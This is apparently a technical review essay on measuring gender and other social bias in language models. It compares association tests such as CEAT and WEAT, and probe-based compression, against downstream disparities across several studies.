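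Their formula does not apply to CEAT, but Orgad and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how large a change their experiment could have missed. The oversampled classifiers scored 0.07 higher than the original ones, but the difference was not significant, so its 95% confidence interval must extend at least 0.07 to either side. If the scores of the subsampled classifiers varied about as much, their average of 0.22 is compatible with a true fall to 0.15, a reduction of almost a third. Orgad and colleagues also discarded runs with non-significant scores, which could have concealed a further fall.

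The small number of runs cannot be the whole explanation, because a fall in the CEAT score as large as the one in the TPR gap correlation would almost certainly have been visible. The number of runs matters most for oversampling, where CEAT and compression both rose. With more runs, the rise in CEAT from 0.22 to 0.29 might have been significant, in which case CEAT would have detected a real change in the encoder. Halving the confidence interval takes four times as many runs, or 40 per group. Each run took Orgad and colleagues seven hours on one graphics card, so comparing two groups of that size would take 560 hours.

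## Whether association scores predict disparities across models

A measure has predictive validity if it predicts an outcome that researchers measure separately. A university entrance exam has it if applicants with higher marks later get better grades. CEAT would have it if models with higher scores showed larger disparities between groups when used for a task. Developers need this property most when they are choosing a language model to build on, because they don't yet have a classifier whose predictions they can check.

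Orgad and colleagues compared fine-tuned versions of one model and found weak links between association scores and disparities for occupations, and moderate ones for coreference. A score could work for that comparison but fail for choosing among different pre-trained models, or the reverse. BERT and GPT-2 differ in their design, their training text and how much their vectors vary between sentences, and any of these could change d without a change in bias. Versions of one model have more in common, but they may also differ less in bias, which leaves less to detect. Orgad and colleagues also measured the score and the disparity on the same fine-tuned classifier, whereas a developer choosing a pre-trained model has only the score from before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can change the bias.

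### Static embeddings made more and less biased

Much early research on debiasing assumed that lower association scores would lead to fairer applications. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no study that had confirmed this, so they tested it on static embeddings in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings and calculated WEAT effect sizes. They then froze the embeddings, trained a system for a task on top of them, and measured the gaps between groups in precision and recall (the true positive rate).

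The researchers used two methods to make embeddings less biased. One removed sentences from the training text, such as those that pair "she" with "housekeeper". The other adjusted the finished vectors, moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst". Reversing either method made the embeddings more biased. The researchers trained hundreds of models in all, for coreference resolution in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish.

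No correlation held across tasks, languages and algorithms. The clearest was a moderate positive one for coreference with word2vec, but it was absent with fastText. In English hate speech detection, the correlation between WEAT and the recall gap was positive when the vectors were moved and negative when sentences were removed, so they cancelled out in the combined data. Spanish gender bias showed no positive correlation under any condition.

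Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected coreference to give the clearest result because both WEAT and WinoBias, their coreference test, use career words. But WEAT test 6 uses words like "salary" and "office", while WinoBias uses occupations such as "physician" and "secretary". In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the English experiments with WEAT words taken from the tasks. For WinoBias, they used its stereotypically male and female occupations as one pair of word sets, and "he" and "him" versus "she" and "her" as the other. They made 45 embeddings for each comparison, more than twice as many as in the earlier study.

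WEAT's correlations with the WinoBias gaps were between 0.83 and 0.91 with these words, but between −0.22 and 0.11 with the standard words of tests 6, 7 and 8. The standard words therefore did not reproduce even the moderate correlation that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found for word2vec.

This contrast is less clear than it looks because Katô and Miyao also used different words to alter the embeddings in each comparison. In the first, they moved words like "physician" towards or away from "he", which directly affects both WEAT and the coreference system. In the second, they moved words like "salary" and "algebra", which may have had little effect on how the system treats physicians. The correlations could therefore be low because WEAT used the wrong words or because the alterations barely changed the WinoBias gaps. Altering embeddings in both directions also creates a wider range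 of bias than one would expect among ordinary embeddings, which raises the correlation.

Matching the words did not help with hate speech. Katô and Miyao picked words typical of hateful and harmless tweets and of tweets about or by each group, but WEAT's correlations with the gaps stayed between −0.23 and 0.33. They suggest this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. In WinoBias, by contrast, the system has to link a pronoun to an occupation, which is close to WEAT's comparison of the vectors for the same pronouns and occupations.

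### Nineteen pre-trained language models

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, made the comparison that matters for choosing a model. They took 19 pre-trained models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and calculated CEAT scores with pleasant and unpleasant words as the attributes. Each group, such as women or Buddhists, got its own score. A model's bias on race, for example, was the variance of its scores across racial groups:

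S(race) = Var(s(Asian), s(Black), s(Hispanic), s(White))

They did the same with four extrinsic measures. For two, they fine-tuned each model to detect toxic comments or hate speech and recorded how often it flagged harmless text that mentioned a group. For the other two, they had the models continue sentences from Wikipedia about members of each group and used classifiers to rate the toxicity and sentiment of the continuations. They then correlated the variances across models.

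Using the variance has two drawbacks. CEAT covered only two genders, and the variance of two scores is the square of half their difference, so it doesn't show which gender scored higher. A model with scores of 0.5 for men and 0.3 for women gets the same variance, 0.01, as one with the scores reversed. Squaring also makes a gap twice as large count four times as much, so one or two extreme models can dominate the correlation.

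In each cell of the table, the first number is the correlation with the original CEAT, and the second is the correlation with a version that uses toxicity words, discussed below.

| Extrinsic measure | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms in detecting toxic comments | −0.12 / 0.04 | −0.06 / 0.08 | 0.28 / 0.42 |
| False alarms in detecting hate speech | −0.12 / 0.17 | −0.05 / 0.49 | 0.23 / 0.43 |
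| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 / 0.91 | 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.56 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 / −0.46 | 0.67 / −0.18 | −0.42 / 0.38 |

The original CEAT predicted almost nothing about gender disparities. Its highest correlation was 0.67, for race and the sentiment of generated text. A second intrinsic measure, based on the probabilities that models assign to words, was just as inconsistent, with correlations from −0.58 to 0.73.

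Cao and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was a mismatch in what the tests measured. Pleasantness is close to sentiment, but three of the four extrinsic measures are about toxicity or hate. So they ran CEAT again with 20 toxic words, such as "stupid", "corrupt" and "garbage", and 20 "anti-toxic" words, such as "hope", "health" and "friend". They picked these by hand from words common in toxic and harmless comments in the data for the first task.

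For gender, the correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Of the nine correlations with toxicity or hate speech measures, eight rose and one stayed the same. The correlations with sentiment fell for gender and race, as expected if each set of words measures its own kind of bias, but the one for religion rose from −0.42 to 0.38.

This is good evidence that the choice of attribute words matters, and weaker evidence that CEAT works with the right words. Most of the new correlations were still not statistically significant. The toxicity words came from the data for toxic comment detection, but the gender correlation for that task rose only to 0.04. If the words were the only problem, that correlation should have improved at least as much as the one for generated text.

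### What so few models can settle

Cao and colleagues used only 12 of the 19 models for the generated text results, because the others were unsuitable for writing text. A correlation has to reach 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level with 12 models, and 0.46 with 19. The 95% confidence interval for the original correlation of 0.21 runs from −0.41 to 0.70. Even the result of −0.12 for gender and toxic comments, which uses all 19 models, is compatible with a true correlation of 0.35. These experiments therefore can't rule out that CEAT has predictive validity, but it shouldn't be assumed.

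A correlation of 0.91 is very unlikely to be chance if the 12 models are independent, but they come from only four families. Eight are versions of GPT-2 or GPT-Neo, an open model of a similar design, and four are versions of BERT or RoBERTa. The GPT models generate text one word after another, but BERT and RoBERTa were not designed to generate text, so Cao and colleagues had them fill in masked words. If the GPT models scored higher on both measures for reasons unrelated to gender, the overall correlation would be high even if CEAT could not rank the models within a family. Cao and colleagues don't report separate correlations for each family, which a developer choosing between two sizes of GPT-2 would need.

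The extrinsic measures are also unstable. When Cao and colleagues made GPT-2's word choices more random by raising its sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1, the share of negative sentences in its continuations of five prompts about Islam rose from 4.6% to 15.6%. Random noise in either the intrinsic or the extrinsic measure weakens the correlation between them. If half of the variance in each is noise, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.4 on average. Some of the low correlations may therefore reflect poor measures of disparity as well as the limits of CEAT.

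### Reports of stronger links

Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, fine-tuned five models on Bias in Bios: three versions of BERT, a smaller model derived from it, and RoBERTa. They report a strong correlation between the resulting disparities and one variant of WEAT. Like CEAT, this variant uses the contextual embedding of the word of interest, but it places the word in templates instead of Reddit comments. They also built their tests around occupations, so the tests match the task much more closely than CEAT's career and family test does.

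Five models are too few for much confidence, since a correlation has to reach 0.88 to be significant. Delobelle and colleagues report that most of the correlations with Bias in Bios were negative, and say this is expected because its score is higher when there is more bias. This is puzzling, because a higher WEAT score normally means more bias too. Unless they reversed one of the scales, a negative correlation means that models with stronger stereotypical associations tended to have smaller disparities. They recommend the WEAT variant because it seems to correlate well with some kind of extrinsic bias, but they also write that current measures "do not correlate with unfair allocations in downstream tasks".

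In a much larger study, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on 131 versions of CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same vector space. They found correlations of up to 0.82 with "downstream performance", meaning how well a model classifies and retrieves images in a suite of 35 tasks. This doesn't measure disparities between groups, so the study does not test whether association scores predict unfair treatment.

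The correlations were highest, between 0.44 and 0.82, for the tests of flowers versus insects and musical instruments versus weapons. Better models seem to learn more clearly that flowers are pleasant and weapons are not. For gender and pleasantness, the significant correlations were negative, at −0.51 and −0.27, and most of those for race and age were not significant. Comparing pre-trained models by their association scores therefore calls for caution, because a difference in scores may partly reflect how well each model has learned from its data.

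A related study, *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025), does measure outcomes that could differ between groups. It tested BLIP-2 and two versions of CLIP. One experiment used 1,000 face images for each of six groups, such as Black women and White men, and calculated how much closer each image was to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. For each image, the model then retrieved the 500 best matches from about 20,000 short sentences, each built around one word. The outcome was the average human rating of how positive the words in the retrieved sentences were. Across 114 analyses of this kind, the average correlation between association and outcome was 0.83.

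These correlations are across images (or texts) within one model rather than across models. They also don't compare groups. If every image of Black women retrieved more negative words by the same amount, the correlation among those images would not change. Both measurements also use the same vectors in nearly the same way, because these models retrieve the texts whose vectors best match the image's. The correlation was still not guaranteed, since it varied and fell to 0.51 for Asian men in one experiment with BLIP-2. But the study mainly shows that associations carry over when the outcome is computed directly from the vectors, whereas fine-tuning a classifier alters the encoder and adds a new head.

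### Associations and decisions in 2026

With current chat models, researchers can study a similar question without embeddings. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, from August 2026, tests whether models that link certain Chilean surnames with high social status also favor people with those surnames. It uses ten surnames associated with the elite, ten common ones and ten rare ones. Each of the eight models received 1,032 prompts, for a total of 8,256 responses.

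The study measured association by giving each model only a surname and having it divide 100 probability points among outcomes of different status, such as attending a more or less prestigious university. It measured decisions by having the models score 192 invented profiles for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile appeared with an elite surname and with a common one, with everything else unchanged. The table gives the average difference between elite and common surnames.

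| Model | Association, probability points | Decision, score points | Decision, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | −0.010 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.052 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.068 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −1.365 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.536 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.026 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.146 | 0.095 |
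| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −1.266 | −0.034 |

All eight models also linked elite surnames with high status more strongly than rare ones, so the association isn't just a response to unusual names. But it had almost no effect on decisions. For five models, the study showed that any effect was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The two GPT models' results were too imprecise to rule out a larger effect, and Llama 4 Maverick slightly preferred elite surnames despite having one of the weakest associations.

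The correlation between association and decision effect across the eight models was 0.201 (p = 0.633), with a very wide 95% confidence interval of about −0.59 to 0.79. That correlation uses decision effects measured in score points. Using the standardized effects in the last column gives about −0.19. The correlation across 80 combinations of surname pair and model was 0.065, which is better evidence against a strong link.

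A more basic problem is that the decisions hardly differed by surname. An association measure can't predict which models discriminate most if almost none of them discriminate. The study does show that a strong association can exist without a measurable disparity, so a high association score alone is not evidence of unfair decisions. The profiles contained explicit evidence for scoring, and the surname might have more influence in a vaguer task. The associations also came from answers to prompts, so the study did not directly test CEAT or the hidden states of chat models.

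### When a link appears

The words in an association test have to represent the bias that matters in the task. Correlations were highest when researchers replaced general words with occupations for a test about occupations, or with toxic words for a measure of toxicity. Matching the words to the task was not enough for hate speech detection, where Katô and Miyao had taken the words directly from the tweets.

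A bias measure can also predict disparities better when it is calculated on the task's own data. Orgad and Belinkov tested this with compression, the probe-based measure, on classifiers trained to predict occupations. Compression explained 57% of the variation in the sufficiency score (R² = 0.567) when they calculated it on the biographies the classifiers had to label, but 2.5% when they used WinoBias sentences. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison with CEAT. Shared data can't always be necessary, though, because the scores behind the 0.91 correlation for toxicity apparently still came from Reddit comments.

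Links also tend to be stronger when there is less training between the two measurements. CEAT's two largest correlations in Cao and colleagues' study were for text generated directly by the pre-trained models, and the correlations in image retrieval also involved no further training. Both detection tasks required fine-tuning, and only one of their 12 correlations with CEAT was significant. This fits the finding that different heads on the same encoder can treat women and men very differently. However, the pattern comes from only a few studies, and the tasks differ in other ways. One exception is the highest correlation for Cao and colleagues' second intrinsic measure, 0.73, which was with hate speech detection, a task that required fine-tuning. Another is the surname study, where the chat models had no training between the two measurements, yet their associations did not carry over.

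Association tests appeal to developers because they need no labelled data and no trained classifier, but the need for a close match removes much of that advantage. Developers must know the task to find the right words, and to check that those words predict disparities, they need several trained systems and a direct measurement of their errors. Once they have those, the direct measurement is usually the better guide. Even in the WinoBias experiments, where the correlations were around 0.9, Katô and Miyao found that an embedding with a WEAT score of zero still had a gap of about 10 F1 points between pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences.

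## Gender extractability as a measure of the representation

Orgad and colleagues proposed an alternative to CEAT that needs no lists of names or career words. They trained a probe to predict gender from the encoder's vectors and measured how easily it learned. Their score, called compression, differed clearly between some groups of classifiers that CEAT did not distinguish.

### Why a probe's accuracy can mislead

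To probe an encoder for gender, a researcher freezes it, runs labelled texts through it, stores the vectors and trains a classifier to predict the labels from them. If the classifier does well on new texts, researchers usually conclude that the encoder represents gender. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the problems with this reasoning. One is that an accuracy such as 87.8% means little without something to compare it with.

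A probe can also succeed by memorizing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this with a control task that gives every word a random part of speech, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. If "table" is randomly labelled a verb, the probe can get it right only by memorizing that label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) applies this test to the lowest layer of ELMo, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. The probe's accuracy was 93.7% on the real parts of speech and 96.3% on the random ones.

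Hewitt and Liang propose reporting selectivity, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. This works for properties of single words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply it to whole sentences. The same difficulty arises with biographies.

### The online code

Voita and Titov instead measure how much effort it takes to learn the labels. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the vectors, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. If gender is easy to learn from the vectors, the receiver can soon predict most of the labels and needs little further information.

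The simplest method is a uniform code, which ignores the vectors. With K possible labels, each label costs log₂ K bits, so n labels cost

L_uniform = n log₂ K

The online code uses a probe to do better:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a type of probe, its training procedure and random seed, and a division of the data into blocks that end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n.
2. The sender transmits the labels in the first block with the uniform code.
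3. Both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
4. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of p, that label costs −log₂ p bits.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the sender has transmitted every label.

The total length is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | xⱼ)

where i runs from 1 to S − 1, pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, and j runs over the examples in the next block, from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁. A correct label to which the probe gave a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits. At 0.5 it costs 1 bit, and at 0.1 it costs 3.3 bits, so confident mistakes are expensive.

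On ELMo's lowest layer, encoding the random part-of-speech labels took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real labels, even though the probe was more accurate on the random labels. The probe could memorize the random labels but needed far more examples to do so.

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, define compression as

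compression = L_uniform / L_online

For 1,000 people labelled as women or men, K is 2 and the uniform code takes 1,000 bits. At a compression of 4.12, the online code takes 1,000/4.12, or about 243 bits, and at 1.70 it takes about 588. Orgad and colleagues' first block was 2% of the data, which here would be 20 labels at one bit each. The other 980 labels then take an average of 0.23 bits each at a compression of 4.12 and 0.58 bits at 1.70. A probe would need 0.23 bits per label if it always gave the correct gender a probability of 85%, and 0.58 bits if it always gave it 67%.

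Even a perfect probe would need 20 bits for the labels in the first block, so compression could not exceed 50. A probe that is often confident and wrong can need more bits than the uniform code, so compression can fall below 1, although Mendelson and Belinkov give that as the minimum.

### Compression in the 2022 study

Orgad and colleagues used a linear probe for both tasks. For the occupation task, the probe predicted the gender of the person in each test biography from the special marker's vector. The test set had equal numbers of women and men in every occupation, so knowing a person's occupation did not help predict their gender.

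For coreference, the probe predicted whether an occupation is stereotypically male or female from the occupation word's vector in WinoBias sentences, with the pronouns masked. The occupations were introduced gradually so that the probe was always tested on ones it had not been trained on. Otherwise, it could have memorized that "nurse" is female and "physician" male.

The bits in the table follow from the average compression in each group.

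| Task and encoder | Compression | Bits per 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations, random weights | 5.61 | 178 |
| Occupations, pre-trained | 10.12 | 99 |
| Occupations, original data | 4.12 | 243 |
| Occupations, oversampled | 8.52 | 117 |
| Occupations, subsampled | 3.57 | 280 |
| Occupations, scrubbed | 1.70 | 588 |
| Coreference, random weights | 0.83 | 1,205 |
| Coreference, pre-trained | 0.96 | 1,042 |
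| Coreference, original data | 1.98 | 505 |
| Coreference, anonymized | 2.07 | 483 |
| Coreference, augmented | 1.50 | 667 |
| Coreference, both | 1.54 | 649 |

Only two of the three ways of altering the biographies, oversampling and scrubbing, changed compression significantly. In coreference, augmentation lowered compression and anonymization raised it slightly, but both lowered CEAT scores.

Compression exaggerates differences at the top of its scale. Oversampling raised it from 4.12 to 8.52, which looks like a larger change than the drop to 1.70 from scrubbing, but oversampling reduced the code length by only 125 bits per 1,000 labels, while scrubbing increased it by 345. Compression also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.24 among the ten encoders trained on the original biographies, so a developer who trained just one could easily get a score of 3 or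 5.

Orgad and colleagues do not make clear whether the compression score of 1.70 for scrubbing comes from probing those encoders with scrubbed or original biographies. If they used scrubbed ones, gender may have been hard to extract only because they had deleted the names and pronouns. They report that a probe identified gender with 68.8% accuracy after scrubbing, compared with 90.7% on the original data. But a probe that is wrong 31.2% of the time, and whose probabilities match how often it is right, needs at least 0.62 bits per label, which limits compression to 1.60. The 68.8% and the 1.70 therefore probably come from different texts. Orgad and colleagues may have measured accuracy on scrubbed biographies and compression on the originals, in which case the scrubbed encoders did represent gender less clearly.

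### The retraining test

If gender is still easy to extract from an encoder whose classifier seems fair, the bias might return when someone trains a new head. Orgad and colleagues tested this by freezing each fine-tuned encoder, discarding its head and training a new one on the original, unaltered data. They call debiasing superficial if it makes the predictions less biased but leaves the encoder biased.

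The table gives the results for occupations before and after retraining.

| Data used to train the encoder | TPR gap, correlation | TPR gap, sum | FPR gap, sum | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.763 → 0.777 | 2.39 → 2.48 | 0.075 → 0.073 | 9.45 → 9.70 |
| Oversampled | 0.729 → 0.813 | 2.15 → 2.59 | 0.085 → 0.068 | 8.32 → 10.91 |
| Subsampled | 0.319 → 0.704 | 1.60 → 2.16 | 0.030 → 0.081 | 1.22 → 8.37 |
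| Scrubbed | 0.704 → 0.714 | 2.02 → 1.99 | 0.057 → 0.059 | 4.93 → 5.24 |

(These are the figures in the paper's appendix. The main table gives sufficiency scores after retraining of 1.32 for subsampling and 0.81 for scrubbing, which do not fit the rest of the results.)

Retraining brought back most of the bias that subsampling had removed. Subsampling had lowered the TPR gap correlation by 0.444, and retraining restored 0.385 of that. The scrubbed encoders hardly changed, and they had the lowest sufficiency score after retraining, 5.24 compared with 9.70 for the original encoders. Oversampling had slightly reduced the sufficiency score and the sum of the TPR gaps, but after retraining both were higher than for the original encoders.

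Compression ranks the four groups in the same order as the sufficiency score and the sum of the TPR gaps, but only after retraining. It therefore seems to indicate how biased a new head trained on the encoder could be, rather than how biased the current classifier is.

In coreference, the effect of augmentation lasted after retraining. The F1 difference rose from 2.30 to 3.67 but stayed well below the 6.07 for the original encoders. With augmentation and anonymization together, it rose only from 2.42 to 2.86. Anonymization alone gave 7.42, significantly worse than no debiasing, as expected from its higher compression.

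"Superficial" is a fair description if other developers will reuse the encoder. It is less fair if the company that trained the classifier deploys it unchanged, because only the classifier's predictions affect the people it classifies. The test also retrains the head on data known to be biased. The earlier experiment with frozen encoders showed that a head trained on balanced data can make much less biased predictions even when gender is easy to extract.

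### How closely compression follows the extrinsic measures

The next table gives R² between compression and each extrinsic measure.

| Extrinsic measure | Occupations, before retraining | Occupations, after | Coreference, before | Coreference, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 difference | not used | not used | 0.821 | 0.709 |
| TPR gap, correlation | 0.046 | 0.304 | 0.222 | 0.006 |
| TPR gap, sum | 0.049 | 0.449 | 0.817 | 0.752 |
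| FPR gap, correlation | 0.001 | 0.120 | 0.021 | 0.054 |
| FPR gap, sum | 0.353 | 0.046 | 0.844 | 0.773 |
| Precision gap, correlation | 0.032 | 0.173 | 0.068 | 0.038 |
| Precision gap, sum | 0.174 | 0.529 | 0.849 | 0.774 |
| Independence | 0.251 | 0.382 | 0.778 | 0.732 |
| Separation | 0.066 | 0.165 | 0.835 | 0.776 |
| Sufficiency | 0.202 | 0.567 | 0.825 | 0.753 |

Before retraining, compression explains less than 5% of the variation in either TPR measure for occupations. This is hardly better than CEAT, and a developer would learn little from compression about which finished classifier treats women and men most equally. After retraining, eight of the nine values for occupations are higher, while CEAT's are all below 0.05. The exception is the sum of the FPR gaps, which was largest for the subsampled encoders after retraining even though their compression was fairly low.

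The high coreference values come mostly from differences between the groups. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that the contrast between the four groups would give an R² of about 0.79, close to the actual 0.82, even if compression had no relation to the F1 difference among systems trained on the same data. Compression clearly separates systems trained with and without augmentation, but these results give little reason to think it can rank two systems trained in the same way.

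The same calculation gives stronger evidence for compression as a measure in occupation prediction than in coreference, even though the R² values are higher in coreference. For sufficiency after retraining, differences between the groups alone would give an R² of only about 0.35, compared with the actual 0.57. So among encoders trained on the same data, more bias probably returned in those with higher compression.

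### Gender words and random encoders

A RoBERTa with random weights has learned nothing about women, men or occupations, but its compression on the biographies was 5.61, higher than the 4.12 for the encoders fine-tuned on the original data.

The likely reason is that the biographies are full of words like "she" and "his". Random weights still give different words different vectors and mix them into the marker's vector, so a probe can learn to detect "she" there. Voita and Titov found something similar when they randomized every layer of ELMo above the lowest. A probe for parts of speech still reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained model, although compression was lower, at 38.5 instead of 58.8.

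*Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes how a probe for grammatical category may mainly recognize particular words and get the category right because those words usually belong to it. Similarly, a high compression on biographies may show only that the encoder preserves the difference between "he" and "she". Any encoder that is useful for translation or summarizing has to preserve that difference, and preserving it isn't a bias in itself.

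Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, count a model as biased only if its compression is clearly above that of the same architecture with random weights. By this standard, Orgad and colleagues' pre-trained and oversampled encoders are biased, but the ones fine-tuned on the original data are not, even though classifiers built on the fine-tuned encoders had a TPR gap correlation of 0.763. A model can fall below the random baseline and still be unfair, because a random encoder passes on gender words indiscriminately, while fine-tuning can discard much of that information but keep enough to affect the predictions.

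Comparing fine-tuned encoders on the same biographies is safer because the gender words are the same for every encoder. Running the probe on scrubbed biographies as well would show how much each score depends on those words.

In the coreference experiment, masking the pronouns largely avoids the problem, and the random encoder's compression was only 0.83. But pre-trained RoBERTa's compression was only 0.96, which means the probe could not learn to predict the stereotypes of new occupations from the model's vectors. A model trained on so much human text probably has such stereotypes, and a linear probe trained on a small set of occupations may have failed to detect them.

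### A person's gender and an occupation's stereotype

Orgad and colleagues use the name "compression" for both tasks, but the probes predict different things. In the occupation task, the probe predicts the gender of the person described. An encoder could represent perfectly that a biography is about a woman without associating women with nursing. In the coreference task, the probe predicts whether an occupation is stereotypically male or female, so it can succeed only if the encoder represents the two groups of occupations differently.

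Compression may follow the extrinsic measures much more closely in coreference because errors there depend more directly on how the system represents gender. A system that represents "secretary" as female is likely to have trouble linking it to "he", which is the error WinoBias measures. For bias to appear in occupation prediction, the head must also connect the person's gender with particular occupations, and whether it does depends largely on its training data.

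The scores for the two tasks therefore shouldn't be compared directly. Fine-tuning on the original data to predict occupations lowered compression from 10.12 to 4.12, so a person's gender became harder to extract. Fine-tuning for coreference raised compression from 0.96 to 1.98, but there the score measures how easily occupational stereotypes can be extracted. The opposite changes do not mean that one task reduced gender bias and the other increased it.

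### DeBERTa and the comparison with CEAT

When Orgad and colleagues repeated the occupation experiment with DeBERTa, compression did worse. Before retraining, its highest R² with any extrinsic measure was 0.083, and CEAT had the higher R² on seven of the nine measures. All of these values are too low to be a real reason to prefer either metric. After retraining, compression had the higher R² on eight of the nine measures, including 0.362 for the sum of the precision gaps, 0.250 for sufficiency and 0.200 for the sum of the TPR gaps.

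Orgad and colleagues describe the trends as the same for both models, which is reasonable for the direction of the changes. But compression explained 57% of the variation in sufficiency after retraining for RoBERTa and only 25% for DeBERTa. With one strong result and one weak one, we can't assume that a third model would behave like RoBERTa.

The comparison with CEAT was also uneven, because only compression was measured on the task's own texts. The probe also learned from thousands of labelled examples, whereas CEAT had only a few lists of words. Compression on task data did better than CEAT on Reddit comments, but showing that probing is a better method than measuring associations would require running both methods on both sets of texts.

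### Information that is present but not used

A probe can show that gender information is present in a vector, but not that the classification head uses it. In Orgad and colleagues' experiment with frozen encoders, for example, the same vectors led to very different TPR gaps depending on the head's training data.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that models can keep information that their task never required. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, yet a probe still identified tense in one simple model with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% when the training data had mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pre-trained word vectors, since the probe's accuracy fell to 60% when the same kind of model started from random word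 vectors.

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed from the vectors the directions that the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. Removing detailed parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 12.3%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56.5%. A probe could also detect with 85% accuracy where phrases begin, but removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy.

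Elazar and colleagues conclude from six such properties that a probe's accuracy is unrelated to how much the model uses the property. That conclusion depends on their use of raw accuracy. For named entities, the probe is 93.5% accurate, but always guessing the most common label gives 86.1%. If we subtract this baseline for each property, the rank correlation between probe performance and the loss of accuracy becomes 0.77. With only six properties, this is not statistically significant either. The result for phrase boundaries still shows that information can be present without being used at that point in the model, but the broader claim is much less secure.

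The opposite error is also possible. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, some middle-layer vectors strongly affected the answer even though a probe recovered little information about the count from them.

Extractability can rise as a model becomes less biased. Mendelson and Belinkov studied models that predict whether one sentence follows from another, and that tend to predict that it does whenever all the words of the second appear in the first. One debiasing method raised accuracy on examples where this shortcut fails from 38.9% to 75.3%, while compression for word overlap rose from 3.2 to 4.8. A model may need to detect a misleading pattern to avoid relying on it. The same could happen with gender, for instance if a classifier learned to correct for differences in how people write about women and men.

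There is good evidence that probe results can bear on what a classifier uses. *Null It Out* (2020) applied the same removal method to gender in Bias in Bios. With BERT, the typical TPR gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and its correlation with the share of women from 0.883 to 0.470. This suggests that the classifier had been using the information that the probes found. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) reports that changing the gender bias in a small language model's input embeddings also changed its bias on a later task.

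The removal results also have a weakness, because a probe may pick up features that only correlate with gender. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that this happens even in a setting designed to prevent it. The TPR gap could change because removing "gender" from a biography's vector also removes signs that the person is a nurse. In *Null It Out*, accuracy fell by 5.51%, which shows that the method removed something useful for predicting occupations.

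Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) argue in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that whether a fine-tuned model uses a feature depends on how extractable the feature was after pre-training and on how much evidence the training data gives for using it. This fits most of Orgad and colleagues' results. In the original biographies, gender helps predict occupation, so the data gives evidence for using it. Subsampling removes that evidence but leaves gender easy to extract, and training a new head on the original data restores the evidence.

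Oversampling is harder to explain this way. It also balances the genders within each occupation, yet the fine-tuned classifiers' TPR gap correlation hardly fell. Orgad and colleagues suggest that repeating the same few biographies may have encouraged the model to learn correlations with gender, but they did not test this.

It should be fairly easy to test whether the occupation classifiers use the gender information in their vectors. The probe and the head are both linear and receive the same vector, so the head can use whatever the probe finds. Researchers could remove the gender directions from the vectors, leave each trained head unchanged, and compare the effect with that of removing random directions. If the subsampled classifiers do not use gender information, their predictions should barely change, while the TPR gaps of the original classifiers should shrink.

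## The case for measuring the representation, premise by premise

In the retraining test, bias returned when Orgad and colleagues trained new heads on encoders whose first classifiers had looked fairer. Results like this support a general argument for measuring representations:

1. A model's outputs can be fair on a test while its representation encodes the bias.
2. The encoded bias can affect later behavior when the head, the task or the prompt changes.
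3. Some intrinsic measure can detect the encoded bias.
4. So output tests alone are not enough.

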